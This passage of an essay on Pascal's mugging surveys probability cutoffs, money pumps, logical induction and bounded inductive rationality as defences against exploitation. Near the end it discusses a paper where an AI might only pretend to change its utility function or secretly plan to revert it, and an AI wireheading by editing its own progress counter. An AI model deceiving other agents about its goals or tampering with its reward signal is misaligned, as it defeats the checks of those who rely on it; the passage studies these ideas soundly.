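Whether a risk falls below the threshold can depend on how someone describes it. The EA Forum's *Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 100 per century, or about 1 in 5 billion per minute. An agent who adopted the mathematician Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 would take the first figure seriously and ignore the second. A company that wanted to run a factory that carried this risk for a century could therefore get her permission by asking separately for each of the more than 52 million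 minutes.

An exploiter can also divide up the outcomes of a single bet. Suppose an agent ignores every outcome with a chance of 1 in 20 or less, and someone offers her a coin toss. If it lands heads, she wins $1. If it lands tails, she loses a whole-dollar amount chosen at random from $1,000 to $1,019. Each of the 20 possible losses has a chance of only 1 in 40, so she ignores them all and accepts a bet that will cost her at least $1,000 half the time.

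Kosonen considers counting two outcomes as the same if the agent has no preference between them. This prevents some arbitrary divisions, but not this one, because the agent would rather lose $1,000 than $1,001. A better rule is to add up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given loss. The chance of losing $1,000 or more is then 1 in 2, so she refuses.

### Which cutoffs survive a money pump?

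Kosonen examines several ways of making the rule precise:

| Version | What the agent ignores | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Any outcome below the threshold | She sees no value in a free ticket with a negligible chance of $1 million |
| Lexical | The same outcomes, except to break ties | She can prefer a gamble that never pays more and sometimes pays less |
| State | Any state of the world below the threshold | Her preferences can be circular |
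| Tail | The best and worst ends of the range of outcomes | She violates the independence axiom |
| Stochastic | The largest gains or losses, if the total chance of one that large is below the threshold | She violates the independence axiom |

Circular preferences allow an ordinary money pump. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores any state with a chance below 2%. She can choose between three gambles:

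- A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $10 whatever the number is.
- C pays $1,000 if the number is 1, and otherwise $1.

She prefers A to B, because she counts a 2% chance of $1,000, which is worth $20. She prefers B to C, because she ignores C's 1% chance of $1,000. But when she compares C with A, she treats the numbers 1 and 2 as separate states, because the gambles pay the same on 1 but not on 2. Each number has only a 1% chance, so she ignores both and prefers C, which pays $1 on the remaining numbers. She will therefore pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with A again and less money.

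She could avoid cycling among the gambles by always dividing the states for all three at once. She would then choose B. But she prefers A when only A and B are available, so someone could change her choice between them by adding C, an option she doesn't want.

The tail and stochastic versions avoid these problems by grouping extreme outcomes together, but they violate independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third one never changes their ranking. For example, suppose a bag holds 98 white balls and two red ones. An agent with a stochastic cutoff of 2% has a ticket that pays $1 if she draws a white ball. If she draws a red one, a coin toss decides whether she wins $1 or loses $1 million. The chance of the big loss is 1%, so she ignores it and values the ticket at 99 cents.

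An exploiter now tells her that, if she draws a red ball, he will let her cancel the coin toss for free. She knows she would accept, because by then the chance of losing $1 million would be 50%. But cancelling would leave her with a 98% chance of $1, which she now values at only 98 cents. So when he offers to withdraw the option for half a cent, she pays him. Whatever happens, she ends up half a cent poorer than if she had kept her ticket and turned down both offers. She has also paid to give up protection against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the exploiter would collect that money, the chance is worth $10,000 to him.

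The agent could save the half cent by planning to keep the coin toss and sticking to her plan. But if she drew a red ball, she would have to risk $1 million on a coin toss to win $1, when she could walk away for free. Kosonen argues that no reasonable view recommends this. The loss could be far larger than $1 million, and the coin could be so biased that she would almost certainly lose.

Versions that measure gains and losses from what the agent already has can escape this pump if she starts with the ticket, but she is vulnerable again if the exploiter offers it to her as something new.

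The tail version doesn't always defeat Pascal's mugger either. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that she will go to heaven, whether or not she pays the mugger. With a threshold of 2%, outcomes as good as the mugger's promise are no longer at the extreme end of her range, so she can't ignore them. She may therefore have to pay him because of an unrelated religious belief.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

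Replacing the cutoff with some other rule can't remove every difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to rank gambles is reckless, timid or intransitive. Under a reckless theory, any sure thing is worth giving up for even a tiny chance of a large enough payoff. Under a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. An intransitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

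Their proof generalises the devil's chain of tickets, in which each swap offers a far longer life at a slightly lower probability. An agent who prefers each new ticket to the one before must either prefer the last ticket to the first, which is reckless, or reject transitivity.

If she denies transitivity and prefers the first ticket, the devil can use her as a money pump by charging her a small fee to return to it and then starting again.

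A cutoff makes her timid, but it may not stop her until very late in the series of swaps. With Monton's threshold, she accepts about 35,200 swaps before refusing one, which leaves her ticket with one chance in 2 quadrillion of working. Even with Buffon's much higher threshold, she accepts about 9,200 and ends up with one chance in 10,000.

Near the threshold, a trader could also persuade the agent to give up almost everything of value. Under tail discounting, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life. The agent would willingly trade the first for the second.

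Bounded utility is also timid, but it satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory, so the trick with the bag of balls doesn't work against it. It has other drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 years is already close enough to the upper bound, the agent should refuse to raise the prize to 10^80 years in return for one extra second of misery on tails.

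An agent with bounded utility can also favor long shots. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good evidence that life was just as happy in the past, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. If the past was happy, the agent's utility is so close to its upper bound that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. The agent may therefore prefer a project that would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. Someone who stood to gain from that project could use the theory to win the agent's support, even if the agent thought the theory almost certainly false.

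*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by treating formal decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set aside without being irrational. That would let someone refuse the mugger without first choosing between recklessness and timidity. But she would still need some way to make decisions when the stakes are huge. If she ignored arguments about huge values, an exploiter could add a huge loss to a bet to stop her from evaluating the bet, as the friend does with the die.

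### A Dutch book against unbounded utility

An agent with unbounded utility and no cutoff can also be exploited. The series of coin-toss offers described earlier, each of which looks good although together they lose exactly 1, comes from Vann McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). The argument only requires that, for any finite amount of utility, some possible outcome is worth more. As Yudkowsky explains in *Trust in Bayes*, utility doesn't have to be proportional to money or lives, and no outcome has to be infinitely good.

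The expected values of McGee's offers add up to 1/2. An agent who accepts only the first ten has one chance in 2,048 of winning 3,069 and otherwise loses 1. Her expected gain is still almost 1/2, but it comes entirely from that small chance of winning. Each further offer she accepts roughly halves the chance and doubles the prize. If she accepts infinitely many, she has no chance of winning.

A cutoff blocks this Dutch book. With Buffon's threshold, an agent accepts the first 12 offers but refuses the thirteenth, because it has only a 1 in 16,384 chance of producing a gain. The agent will probably still lose 1, but the loss is no longer certain.

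In practice, the cutoff's weaknesses are more dangerous than the one McGee's bookmaker exploits. The bookmaker needs the agent to accept infinitely many offers, with stakes that no real bookmaker could pay, whereas the friend with the die needs only one roll. But the impracticality of McGee's scheme doesn't make an agent with unbounded utility safe, because Pascal's mugger doesn't need infinitely many offers either.

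### What if the agent only delays?

An agent who follows the suspicion heuristic but has no cutoff counts small probabilities in full when she finally decides. She therefore refuses the bet on the die, and the exploiter with the bag of balls can't get her to pay him. But Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma still applies to her, because it concerns how she ranks gambles. If her utility is unbounded, she is just as reckless however long she deliberates.

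Delay helps against McGee's Dutch book. An agent who spends at least a minute on each offer can never accept infinitely many. If the bookmaker instead shows her the whole series at once, she can use the time to work out that she will lose 1 whichever toss is the first to land heads. Pascal's mugging involves no sure loss that she could discover by thinking longer.

Redescription is a problem for her too, because someone could divide one serious risk into millions of tiny ones and give her a reason to deliberate about each. At first she loses only time. But if a decision has a deadline, delaying can have the same result as treating the probability as zero.

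Suppose a landlord wants to remove a fire door and gives his tenants five minutes to object. If a tenant spends ten minutes on every argument about a small chance of a terrible loss, she misses the deadline and he removes the door. He has exploited her delay without changing any of her beliefs. She can protect herself by choosing the option that is easier to reverse while she thinks. In this case, she can object at once and withdraw the objection if she changes her mind.

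## Can resistance to exploitation be built into an agent's design?

Rupert hoped that researchers could find a mathematical standard for decisions that would make an agent hard to mug. The model for this was logical induction, a theory that sets such a standard for beliefs.

Logical induction concerns uncertainty that an agent could remove just by thinking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who hasn't calculated it might reasonably say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the same axioms as 1 + 1 = 2, so the theory requires her to be equally sure of both. An agent who met this requirement would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows, so she would gain nothing by thinking longer. Any theory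 of the suspicion heuristic therefore has to describe agents who haven't finished thinking.

### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each day she sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical statement. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means she is 75% confident that the statement is true. She has to buy or sell shares at those prices. A slow but reliable process publishes a growing list of theorems.

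The traders are computer programs that take her prices so far as input and output orders to buy and sell. Their running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Their orders must also change smoothly as the prices change. Otherwise, a statement such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because every trader would buy it at 49 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents, when it is false.

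Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem appears on the list on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which is the most it could have lost. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, so after 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing.

A trader exploits the agent if there is a limit to what the trader could lose but no limit to what it could gain. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these possible gains and losses on a given day by valuing the trader's shares in every way that the list of theorems has not yet ruled out. An agent is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), states that no such trader can "reliably make money" from the agent's prices.

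Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. The program combines the traders' strategies into one, adding more of them each day, and then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. The standard rules out only the Dutch books that a reasonably fast program could construct, but it still has many consequences. For example, if no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to put the chance that a distant digit is a 7 at about 10%.

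### Would a logical inductor pay the mugger?

The limit on the traders' computing time doesn't exclude Pascal's mugger, since naming a larger number takes hardly any computation. But he doesn't exploit anyone in the sense the theory forbids, because that would require him to be able to gain without limit, and he can take only what the agent has.

The standard also allows any finite number of bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if someone ruined a logical inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day by setting every price to zero, it would still be a logical inductor. An agent could likewise lose everything to a mugger that day and still meet the standard.

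Traders profit most obviously from statements that the list of theorems later confirms, but nothing may ever confirm or refute a promise about people outside the Matrix. The theory still puts some limits on beliefs about such statements, because a trader can also profit from inconsistent prices. Suppose the list shows that at least one of two statements is true but never shows which. If the agent sells ten shares in one at 20 cents each and ten in the other at 30 cents each, the buyer has paid $5 for shares worth at least $10.

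Likewise, a trader would profit if the agent kept pricing each of 1,000 incompatible muggers' stories at 5 cents, since at most one of them could be true. The theory therefore builds in Yudkowsky's point that such stories can't all be credible, but it doesn't determine how seriously the agent should take any one of them.

The theory of logical induction also prevents an agent from permanently assigning zero probability to a mugger's claim if nothing ever refutes it. Suppose a trader starts with $1 and spends 50 cents on a share in such a claim when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar. If the price sank towards zero, the trader could collect any number of shares, each worth $1 if the claim were true. These possible winnings count as exploitation even if the trader never receives a cent, so a logical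 inductor's probability for the claim must settle above zero. A rule that permanently treated probabilities below some cutoff as zero would therefore violate the theory's standard.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this probability is at least C × 2^−K, where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out the claim, and C is a constant. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, its probability settles no lower than about C × 10^−301.

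This bound resembles the Solomonoff prior in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* and has the same weakness. If a logical inductor multiplied its probabilities by utilities with no upper limit, the mugger could name a number large enough to make it pay. However, Garrabrant and colleagues define expected values only for quantities with known bounds. An agent built on their theory could resist the mugger if its utility had a low enough upper limit, but its resistance would then come from that limit rather than from its probabilities.

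The suspicion heuristic is a rule about where to use computing time, and the theory offers even less help with that. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe cannot concentrate on one question, such as whether the mugger's argument contains a mistake. They also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day by which the agent will be almost certain of it. An agent that waits for a proof that the argument is wrong therefore has no general way to work out how long to wait. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists as a related gap the lack of a useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a particular task.

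### Hypotheses that lose their standing

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) later applied a similar idea to choices. It describes an agent who faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, she picks an option, estimates the reward it will bring, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. She cares only about the reward from the current decision.

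The agent consults a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward for choosing it. She has to meet two requirements:

- In the long run, her estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards she receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than she estimates infinitely often, she must keep testing it by following its recommendation. She adds up the reward minus the promise for each test, and she may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this total keeps falling without limit.

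Under the first requirement alone, the agent could choose badly as long as she expected little. The second makes her raise her estimates to match any hypothesis whose reward predictions prove accurate, and she then has to earn rewards that justify those estimates.

Oesterheld and colleagues design an agent to resist exploitation by holding an auction among hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, then subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's wealth and adds the reward received. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a terrible record eventually gets another chance.

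Suppose a mugger comes back before every decision and never delivers anything. The agent gets a reward of 0.5 for keeping her wallet and 0 for paying. The hypothesis Keep recommends keeping the wallet and promises 0.5, while the hypothesis Pay recommends paying and promises 1. Both start with a wealth of 1. In round n, Keep receives an allowance of 1/n and Pay receives 1/(4n). These allowances follow a formula that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest.

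| Round | Pay's wealth and bid | Keep's bid | What the agent does | Pay's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Pays | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Keeps her wallet | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | Keeps her wallet | 0.458 |
| 4 | 0.458 | 0.5 | Keeps her wallet | 0.521 |
| 5 | 0.521 | 0.5 | Pays | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Keeps her wallet | 0.092 |

Pay next wins in round 34 and then in round 249. By then, a reward of 1 has been promised four times and the agent has received nothing, so Pay's record is −4. The agent never stops paying completely, but each gap between payments is about seven times as long as the last, and it pays only eight times in the first million rounds.

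The mugger can't speed this up by promising more. Once the promise is larger than Pay's wealth, the bid depends only on that wealth, which failed promises have used up. This is close to what Rupert hoped for, because a kind of argument that keeps failing loses its influence on the agent's actions.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result. If one option in each round guarantees a minimum reward, and a fast program can identify that option and its minimum, then in the long run the agent's average reward will be at least the average of those minimums. They interpret this to mean that the agent is immune to schemes for extracting money.

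The result covers opponents who can predict the agent. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the first option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's own program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. She can never get the 1, because if she takes the second option, her program hasn't chosen the first. A deterministic agent who knew all the consequences of her own program would run into a contradiction, since she would know which option she was going to choose and that the other was better. The kind of agent Oesterheld and colleagues describe learns to take the 0.5.

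Other learning agents could still push the agent into a poor deal. If two such agents play the same game repeatedly, the theory guarantees each of them only about as much as it could get if the other tried to minimize its reward. Suppose they can split a reward of 1, and each gets 0.1 if they fail to agree. Some pairs of agents that meet both requirements will settle on a split close to 0.11 and 0.89.

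### A payoff that comes once or never

These guarantees concern averages over an endless series of decisions, so an agent could lose her wallet in each of her first million rounds and still satisfy them. In the example above, she pays in round 1, so a mugger who asks for everything she owns would get it at their first meeting.

If she can never observe the promised payoff, she receives no reward for it, just as if the promise had been broken. She would soon learn not to pay for the rescue of people outside the Matrix. She would also learn to stop giving to a forest that will mature after her death, unless her designer included an estimate of the forest's value in her rewards. But then her protection would depend on how enormous payoffs are counted in that estimate.

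If the mugger keeps his promise once, in round 249, she receives the full reward of 1. Pay's wealth rises to about 1, so it wins round 250 as well. He delivers nothing that time, and Pay's wealth falls almost to zero, so he gains only one extra payment from his one success.

This depends on the limit on rewards. If the mugger could deliver a reward of 10^60 in round 249, Pay would have enough wealth to win about 10^60 more rounds, even if he never delivered anything again. The proof that the agent keeps testing promising hypotheses also uses the limit, because it ensures that a hypothesis that has saved up a wealth of 1 can bid the full amount of any promise.

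Pay also loses its wealth quickly because it promises a guaranteed reward. Bostrom's mugger only needs Pascal to believe there is a tiny chance of one. Suppose the maximum reward of 1 stands for 10^18 happy days, so a wallet worth one happy day has a value of 10^−18. At Pascal's odds of 10^−16, paying is worth 10^−16 on average, or 100 times the wallet. A hypothesis that recommends paying can therefore promise just 10^−16, and it loses only that much each time the mugger fails to deliver. Starting with a wealth of 1, it could win more than 10^16 rounds before running out, which would take over 300 million years at one round per second.

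If Pascal's odds were correct, paying would be the right policy by the theory's standard. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents learn to get at least the average reward of any random lottery they are offered, if a fast program can compute that average. The agent would need an enormous number of rounds to learn that Pascal's lottery has no prize.

### Agents that avoid only pointless losses

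The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a looser design in 2014, called an "unlosing" agent. It starts with preferences that may be as inconsistent as a person's and a rule against losing pointlessly. If its preferences are circular, like those of the agent who keeps paying to swap tea, cocoa and coffee, it remembers what it started with and turns down the swap that would complete the circle. It repairs its preferences only when they are about to cause it a loss, and as it faces more choices it behaves more and more like an expected utility maximiser.

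Armstrong defined a pointless loss as one with no possibility of benefit. Paying Pascal's mugger could bring a benefit, so the rule doesn't forbid it. The rule doesn't require payment either, so Armstrong proposed that an agent consider how many such offers she expects to receive. She can refuse them all if she expects only a few thousand, but she should accept them if she expects so many independent offers that the gains would almost certainly exceed the costs.

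Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has one chance in 1,000 of winning $5,000. Someone who buys ten tickets has a 99% chance of winning nothing, but someone who buys 10,000 has only about one chance in 2,000 of losing money. An unlosing agent could turn down the ten tickets and buy the 10,000. Pascal's chance of a payoff is only 10^−16, so he would keep his wallet unless he expected far more offers than he could ever pay for.

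One of Armstrong's readers objected that repeated muggings aren't independent, because if the agent has misjudged the odds of the first, she has probably misjudged the rest in the same way. Unlike tickets in an honest lottery, which can win or lose separately, promises that depend on the Matrix will all fail if there is no Matrix. Another weakness is that her choice depends on a forecast that other people can influence. Someone who wants her to accept an offer can try to persuade her that many more like it are coming.

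### Changing what the agent wants

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider a more drastic solution. They imagine an advanced AI that wants only paperclips. Someone who claims to control the whole universe threatens to eradicate paperclips everywhere unless the AI hands over a small amount of resources. Even if the AI gives the threat only a 10^−12 chance of being genuine, it may do better to comply. Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI might therefore rewrite its utility function so that giving in to such threats no longer maximises its utility.

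While the AI is deciding whether to change its utility function, it still has its old one, so it will make the change only if it expects more paperclips as a result. According to Miller and colleagues, it will usually expect this only if it cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. A blackmailer who can see that the AI will never give in has little reason to threaten it.

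But becoming immune to a mugger would rarely benefit the AI by its old utility function. Suppose he demands resources that could make a million paperclips and threatens to destroy 10^30 paperclips. If the threat has a 10^−12 chance of being genuine and complying would prevent it, complying saves 10^18 paperclips in expectation. Let q be the chance that a mugger with real powers would carry out his threat against an immune AI, perhaps because he hadn't noticed the change. Immunity then loses q × 10^18 paperclips in expectation and saves a million, so it is worthwhile only if q is below 10^−12. If he threatens 10^40 paperclips instead, with the same chance of being genuine, q must be below 10^−22.

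Promises give the AI even less reason to change its utility function. An AI that can't be tempted will miss genuine offers along with false ones, and save only the resources that frauds would have taken. A mugger who arrives before the change could also promise the AI a vast number of paperclips for leaving the function alone.

An AI that decided to change itself to refuse blackmail would have to define blackmail, which Miller and colleagues point out is hard. If two people have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, someone who insists on $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while someone who asks for $50 seems reasonable. A barista also refuses to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. If the AI defined blackmail too broadly, it couldn't bargain or buy anything. A ceiling on its utility would be easier to define but would bring the usual problems of bounded utility.

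Other agents might also doubt that the change was real, because the AI would do best by its old utility function if it only pretended to change or secretly arranged to change back later. Miller and colleagues expect such an AI to make its new utility function easy for others to check.

### Suspicion in AI systems

Rupert hoped that a built-in version of the heuristic would stop an AI from wireheading. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that measures its progress with a number in its memory and then discovers that it can change the number directly. They argue that its designers were mistaken about its goal, which was a high number all along. If they are right, the suspicion heuristic wouldn't help, because tampering would reliably achieve the AI's goal, with no tiny probability involved and nobody trying to exploit it.

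AI developers can also write a similar rule in ordinary language and train a model to follow it. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic asks Claude to stay firm against seemingly compelling arguments for crossing these limits, including arguments Claude comes up with itself. Claude may admit that an argument is interesting and plausible and still refuse. More generally, Anthropic wants Claude to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with basic values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing the reasoning seems.

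Unlike Rupert's rule, this one lets Claude refuse without finding the flaw in the argument. It also applies when there is no mugger. But it is triggered by a persuasive case for doing something forbidden, whatever the size of the promised payoff. A good argument for helping to build such a weapon would trigger it even if the promised benefit were small and likely. A stranger's promise to save 3↑↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars would not trigger it, because handing over five dollars crosses none of the limits.

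## Which sound arguments would the heuristic hold up?

A lot of good advice concerns a small chance of something terrible. People fasten their seat belts and pay engineers to inspect bridges, although any one trip or inspection will almost certainly make no difference. An agent who stopped to think whenever the stakes were large and the probability small would delay acting on this advice as well as on the mugger's argument. Suppose she hears 1,000 such arguments in a year, ten of them from frauds, and spends an extra ten minutes on each. She spends less than two hours on the frauds' arguments and 165 hours on the other 990.

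Rupert's trigger is narrower because it covers only arguments that other people could use against the agent. But the agent still has to recognise those arguments, and large stakes and small probabilities are the easiest signs to notice.

### One-in-a-million risks

In *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, Lewis (2023) argues that people routinely and sensibly guard against risks as small as one in a million. If so, Pascal's mugging is no reason to ignore a risk of that size or larger.

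One of Lewis's examples is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and Lewis thinks engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still carry a spare engine, and pilots still plan for an engine failure before each take-off. A pilot who skipped this step would almost certainly land safely. The trigger shouldn't apply here, because engineers have already deliberated, using the records of millions of flights.

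Lewis puts the chance of an asteroid impact big enough to be a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. If it killed all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 800 to 8,000 deaths per century. Removing the risk would be worth $8 billion to $80 billion at $10 million a life, roughly what American regulators use, but only $4 million to $40 million at the $5,000 a life that an effective charity might need. Lewis says of all his examples that if these precautions are unreasonable, it is because the numbers don't add up, and ordinary arithmetic can settle whether an asteroid survey is worth its cost.

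Voting involves even smaller probabilities. Lewis cites an estimate that one vote has a k/n chance of deciding an election with n voters, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. With 50 million voters and a k of 5, the chance is one in 10 million. If a win for the better party would be worth $500 to each of 70 million people, a vote for it is worth $3,500 in expectation, nearly all of it to others. A voter can check the size of the electorate, so she has no special reason for suspicion. She would have one if a canvasser told her that the election would decide the fate of civilisation, because he could have made up that payoff.

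### Four ways to narrow the trigger

The simplest proposal is to ignore the warning unless the probability is below some level, such as Lewis's one in a million. But whether a risk falls below that level depends on how the agent divides it up, which is also a problem for probability cutoffs. Thorstad (2025), in Reflective Altruism's *The nontrivial probability gambit*, quotes an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that driving 500 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. A five-mile trip then carries a risk of one in 100 million. If a seat belt halves that risk, it gives a driver with 40 years to live about six more seconds of life on average, and fastening it takes perhaps three seconds. The belt is worth wearing even though it has only one chance in 200 million of saving her on that trip. A commenter under Lewis's post puts the lifetime risk of dying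 in a car crash at about 1%. Lewis therefore suggests that a risk should not count as Pascalian if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

The second proposal is to ask what evidence supports the probability. According to the newsletter Future Matters, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell commented on Lewis's post that a probability can be as small as you like without being Pascalian if there is robust evidence for it. His argument extends the voting example. When the electorate doubles, each vote is half as likely to be decisive but affects twice as many people, so voting is worth as much as before. Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion has no comparable evidence and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

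Being unsure of a probability is not in itself a reason to act as if it were lower. If an agent thinks one in 10,000, one in a million and one in 100 million are equally likely to be the right figure, her average is about one in 30,000, well above the middle estimate. Lewis prefers to account for weak evidence by starting from a sceptical prior and then taking the resulting number at face value. Requiring evidence also counts against any new danger. Another commenter points out that engineers learned to make aircraft safe partly by crashing them, but nobody can destroy humanity thousands of times to find out what goes wrong.

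The agent could also ask whether the speaker gains if she complies. One commenter suggests, without having tested it, that people reject large payoffs with poorly supported probabilities as a defence against con men. But honest people also profit from giving advice. A mechanic who says that a car's brakes are failing will charge for the repair, and astronomers who warn about asteroids want money for telescopes. Their financial interest matters less when someone else can inspect the brakes or check the orbits.

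The last proposal is a reversal test, which another commenter under Lewis's post prefers to any threshold. The agent should treat an argument for an act as a mugging if the same reasoning supports an incompatible act equally well. The argument for handing over the wallet fails this test, because an unseen "anti-mugger" might reward Pascal for keeping it.

An argument can fail the test even when the danger is likely. In the commenter's example, a woman called Cassie makes 100 precise, correct predictions and then predicts that her country will probably explode. Everyone must stamp the same foot at once to save it, but nobody knows which foot, and stamping the wrong one will destroy the country immediately. A politician starts a campaign for the left foot. The commenter would ignore him, but thinks it might be worth asking Cassie which foot to stamp. The suspicion heuristic gives good advice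 in this kind of case, because more information could show which act is correct.

Balfour raises an objection to such a test. His Pascal is choosing between two shops, and the mugger warns him that on the way to one of them he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange branding, which might make some future leader more impulsive. The mugger answers that the two stories needn't be equally plausible, and that even the slightest difference decides the matter for someone who maximises expected utility. This is a good objection to the claim that opposite possibilities cancel, but it is weaker against a test that only tells the agent when to think longer, because such a test doesn't need an exact balance.

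Another weakness of the reversal test is that anyone can invent an opposite story about sound advice. For example, a seat belt might trap a driver in a burning car. The driver can dismiss this story because crash records show that belts save far more people than they trap, so the test also relies on evidence.

In this table, each "yes" is a reason for suspicion:

| Case | Chance below one in a million? | Weak evidence? | Does the speaker gain? | Equally good case for the opposite? |
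|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's mugger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| Seat belt | Per trip, but not over a lifetime | No | No | No |
| Asteroid survey | At or below it, per century | No | Yes, in funding | No |
| Appeal to reduce extinction risk | Not the risk itself, but perhaps one person's effect on it | Partly | Often | Disputed |

If one "yes" were enough, the agent would have to deliberate about all four cases. The best rule seems to combine evidence and gain. The agent asks whether someone who profits from a false claim could have made this one without her finding out. This rule flags the mugger but not the seat belt or the survey. When she comes up with an argument herself, there is no speaker to suspect, so she has to rely on the evidence.

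### A pint to save humanity

Balfour's dialogue shows how a mugging can use a real payoff. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery, which also makes vaccines, needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, so if a billion people are alive at any time, about ten quadrillion (10^16) people could still live.

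Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the pint has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives, or ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. This still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days at the mugger's figure of 20,000 days in a life (the mugger mistakenly says 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

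Pascal can look up how long the Earth will last, but both of his probabilities are guesses about a story he has just heard from a man who wants a drink. The rule about evidence and gain would therefore make him suspicious, even though the payoff is realistic.

It works less well on Balfour's second mugging, the one about the shops. The mugger tells Pascal that every action might destroy humanity, so he must constantly work out which is least dangerous. Nobody profits from this, and an agent who responded by deliberating longer about every action would be doing what the mugger told her to. She would do better to decide once how to treat such stories and not reconsider them before each action.

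### Is extinction too unlikely to worry about?

People who work on extinction risk often reply that the probabilities are far higher than in Pascal's wager. Ozy Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, asked people in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade and heard figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%. Brennan guesses about 1%, which is still an ordinary probability, close to the chance that someone has red hair. Future Matters reported in 2022 that forecasters in the Samotsvety group gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI taking over by 2100.

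The broadest estimate comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They gave a median chance of 5%, or 10% on one version of the question, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, replies that researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median.

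The FAQ also discusses an experiment in which a different way of asking lowered people's estimates of extinction risk by nearly six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 5% into about one in 20 million. The experimenters first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace points out that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that people who meant one in a million would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair reply, but if a change of wording can have such an effect, the 5% is at best a rough figure.

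Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks that what matters is the chance that the agent's own act changes the outcome, which these figures don't measure. He imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and that a stranger offers to fix the toss in return for the agent's wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

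Thornley believes that an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough, because most people are about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, because the same is true of millions of people who have no influence on either.

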